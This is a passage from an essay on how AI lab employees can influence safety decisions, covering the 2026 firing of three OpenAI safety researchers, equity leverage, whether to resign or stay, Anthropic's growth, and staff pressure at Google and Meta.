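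On 1 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Some of the alleged violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all recently posted about AI safety. On 11 September Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

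Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. If people could now lose their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they argued, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is".

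Three employees fired by OpenAI told Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that the company had punished them for being outspoken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules were. A lab that holds dangerous information needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle it.

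Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other staff more cautious. Suppose an engineer wants to show an outside evaluator worrying test results but isn't sure whether the rules allow it. After seeing three colleagues lose their jobs, the engineer will probably wait for permission or drop the idea. Clear written rules would reduce this problem and make it easier to tell whether OpenAI was enforcing them equally against its critics and other employees.

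### Shares, secrecy and automated research

Unvested shares weaken employees' threat to leave, though Curi reports that top researchers can negotiate favourable vesting schedules. Faster vesting makes employees richer and freer to object.

OpenAI once went further and used shares that employees had already earned as leverage. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in 2024, OpenAI said he could keep his vested equity only if he promised not to disparage the company. He refused to sign, not knowing that he would eventually keep the equity anyway. Someone with a family to support might well have signed.

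A researcher who quits over a dangerous result may be unable to describe it without breaking a confidentiality agreement or helping someone misuse it. The public then hears a general warning and an equally general denial. Outside evaluators with good access can confirm or reject the researcher's claim without publishing the details, but they depend on the company for that access.

Automated research could remove employees' bargaining power. In the earlier example, ten resignations cost $300 million because each researcher was hard to replace. If AI could do most of their work and each departure cost only $3 million, the total would fall to $30 million. Coxon feared that a coming model would have research ideas as good as his and need little more than an instruction to do good research.

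Employees would lose their influence once AI could replace them, which might be when they most want to use it. For example, Anthropic's strictest duties to delay a model begin at about the point where AI could replace its researchers. The researchers could then no longer enforce those duties by threatening to quit. Staff who want binding limits on AI that improves itself therefore have good reason to demand them now.

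### Whether to stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether this is good advice probably depends on the person's job. A pretraining researcher who leaves slows the lab down a little, at least until it hires a replacement. But if a researcher who finds flaws in models before release leaves, the lab may move just as fast and miss more flaws.

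The letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published the same day contains a strong argument for staying. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. Outside experts would have trouble studying a model that only the lab's employees can use. Even after losing their jobs, the three wanted to restore the conditions for this work inside OpenAI.

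Resignations also change who remains. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a reckless launch. If half of them resign and the lab replaces them with people who would not object, the next protest will have 15 supporters instead of 30. A lab could become less careful this way even if everyone who left had good reasons. Threatening to resign together over a specific demand would give the company more reason to concede before anyone left.

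People can also use the argument for staying to excuse almost anything. Kokotajlo recalls people at the labs saying that they would gather power and credibility first and use them for good later. He calls this a moral debt, because a lab takes the risk now and promises the benefit later. He also found OpenAI's leaders very good at listening to concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. An employee who gets this response may feel influential without having changed anything. Coxon suggested that people also stay because watching the next model train makes them feel less powerless.

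People who leave can still work on safety, but they have less access to models, compute and internal discussions. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies so that they don't assess themselves. One researcher told Kokotajlo that leaving a lab was like giving up citizenship, because nobody would protect him any more.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Employees who stayed helped end a donation and probably influenced OpenAI's policy on state laws, but neither they nor the people who resigned clearly slowed a lab down. Staying is most useful for people who would leave if the company crossed a line they had chosen in advance, because managers have much less reason to listen to someone who will stay whatever the company does.

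### Early believers and later hires at Anthropic

Hiring many new people may also change a lab. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. By its listing in November 2026, the company had more than 5,000 staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

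On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on closing the loop, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

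Five people are a small sample of such a large company, and former employees are more likely than current ones to be disappointed with it. Early staff at almost any fast-growing company also complain that it has changed. But growth makes some change likely. If 200 of a company's first 250 employees joined for safety, those 200 would go from 80% of its staff to 4% once it employed 5,000 people.

Later hires may also care about safety, and Anthropic tries to select people who do. But many of them work in sales and other commercial jobs, so they would add more weight to a company-wide petition than to a threat to stop research. A few people who know how to manage a large training run could still delay a model by leaving. The listing should make leaving easier for early researchers whose shares have vested.

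A strong mission can discourage dissent. Coxon described lively arguments inside Anthropic, but also colleagues who called themselves "ants" and willingly moved to less interesting, lower-status work when the mission required it. Jeff Wu, who worked at both companies, thought Anthropic could justify racing its competitors only with a story in which they were evil. Someone who believes that story may be very worried about AI and still oppose any delay.

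### Pressure at Google and Meta

Employees can pressure product-first companies too. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. The protesters appealed to the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", a promise that had nothing to do with AGI.

Seven of the twenty signatories listed most prominently on *Pacing the Frontier* worked for Google or Meta. They included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, whom Zuckerberg had hired from OpenAI a year earlier. According to Huxiu, Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised control was more dangerous. Zhao would be very expensive to replace, but his signature did not bring Meta's public support, whereas Amodei's and Chen's signatures brought the public support of their companies.

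Part of the difference is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders already agreed with the petition and Zuckerberg did not. His researchers also have less to appeal to, because he recruited them with pay, compute and the promise that their work would reach billions of people, and none of these requires or rules out slower development. A Meta researcher who wants development to slow therefore has to persuade Zuckerberg that he is wrong about the danger, or find an employer who already agrees.
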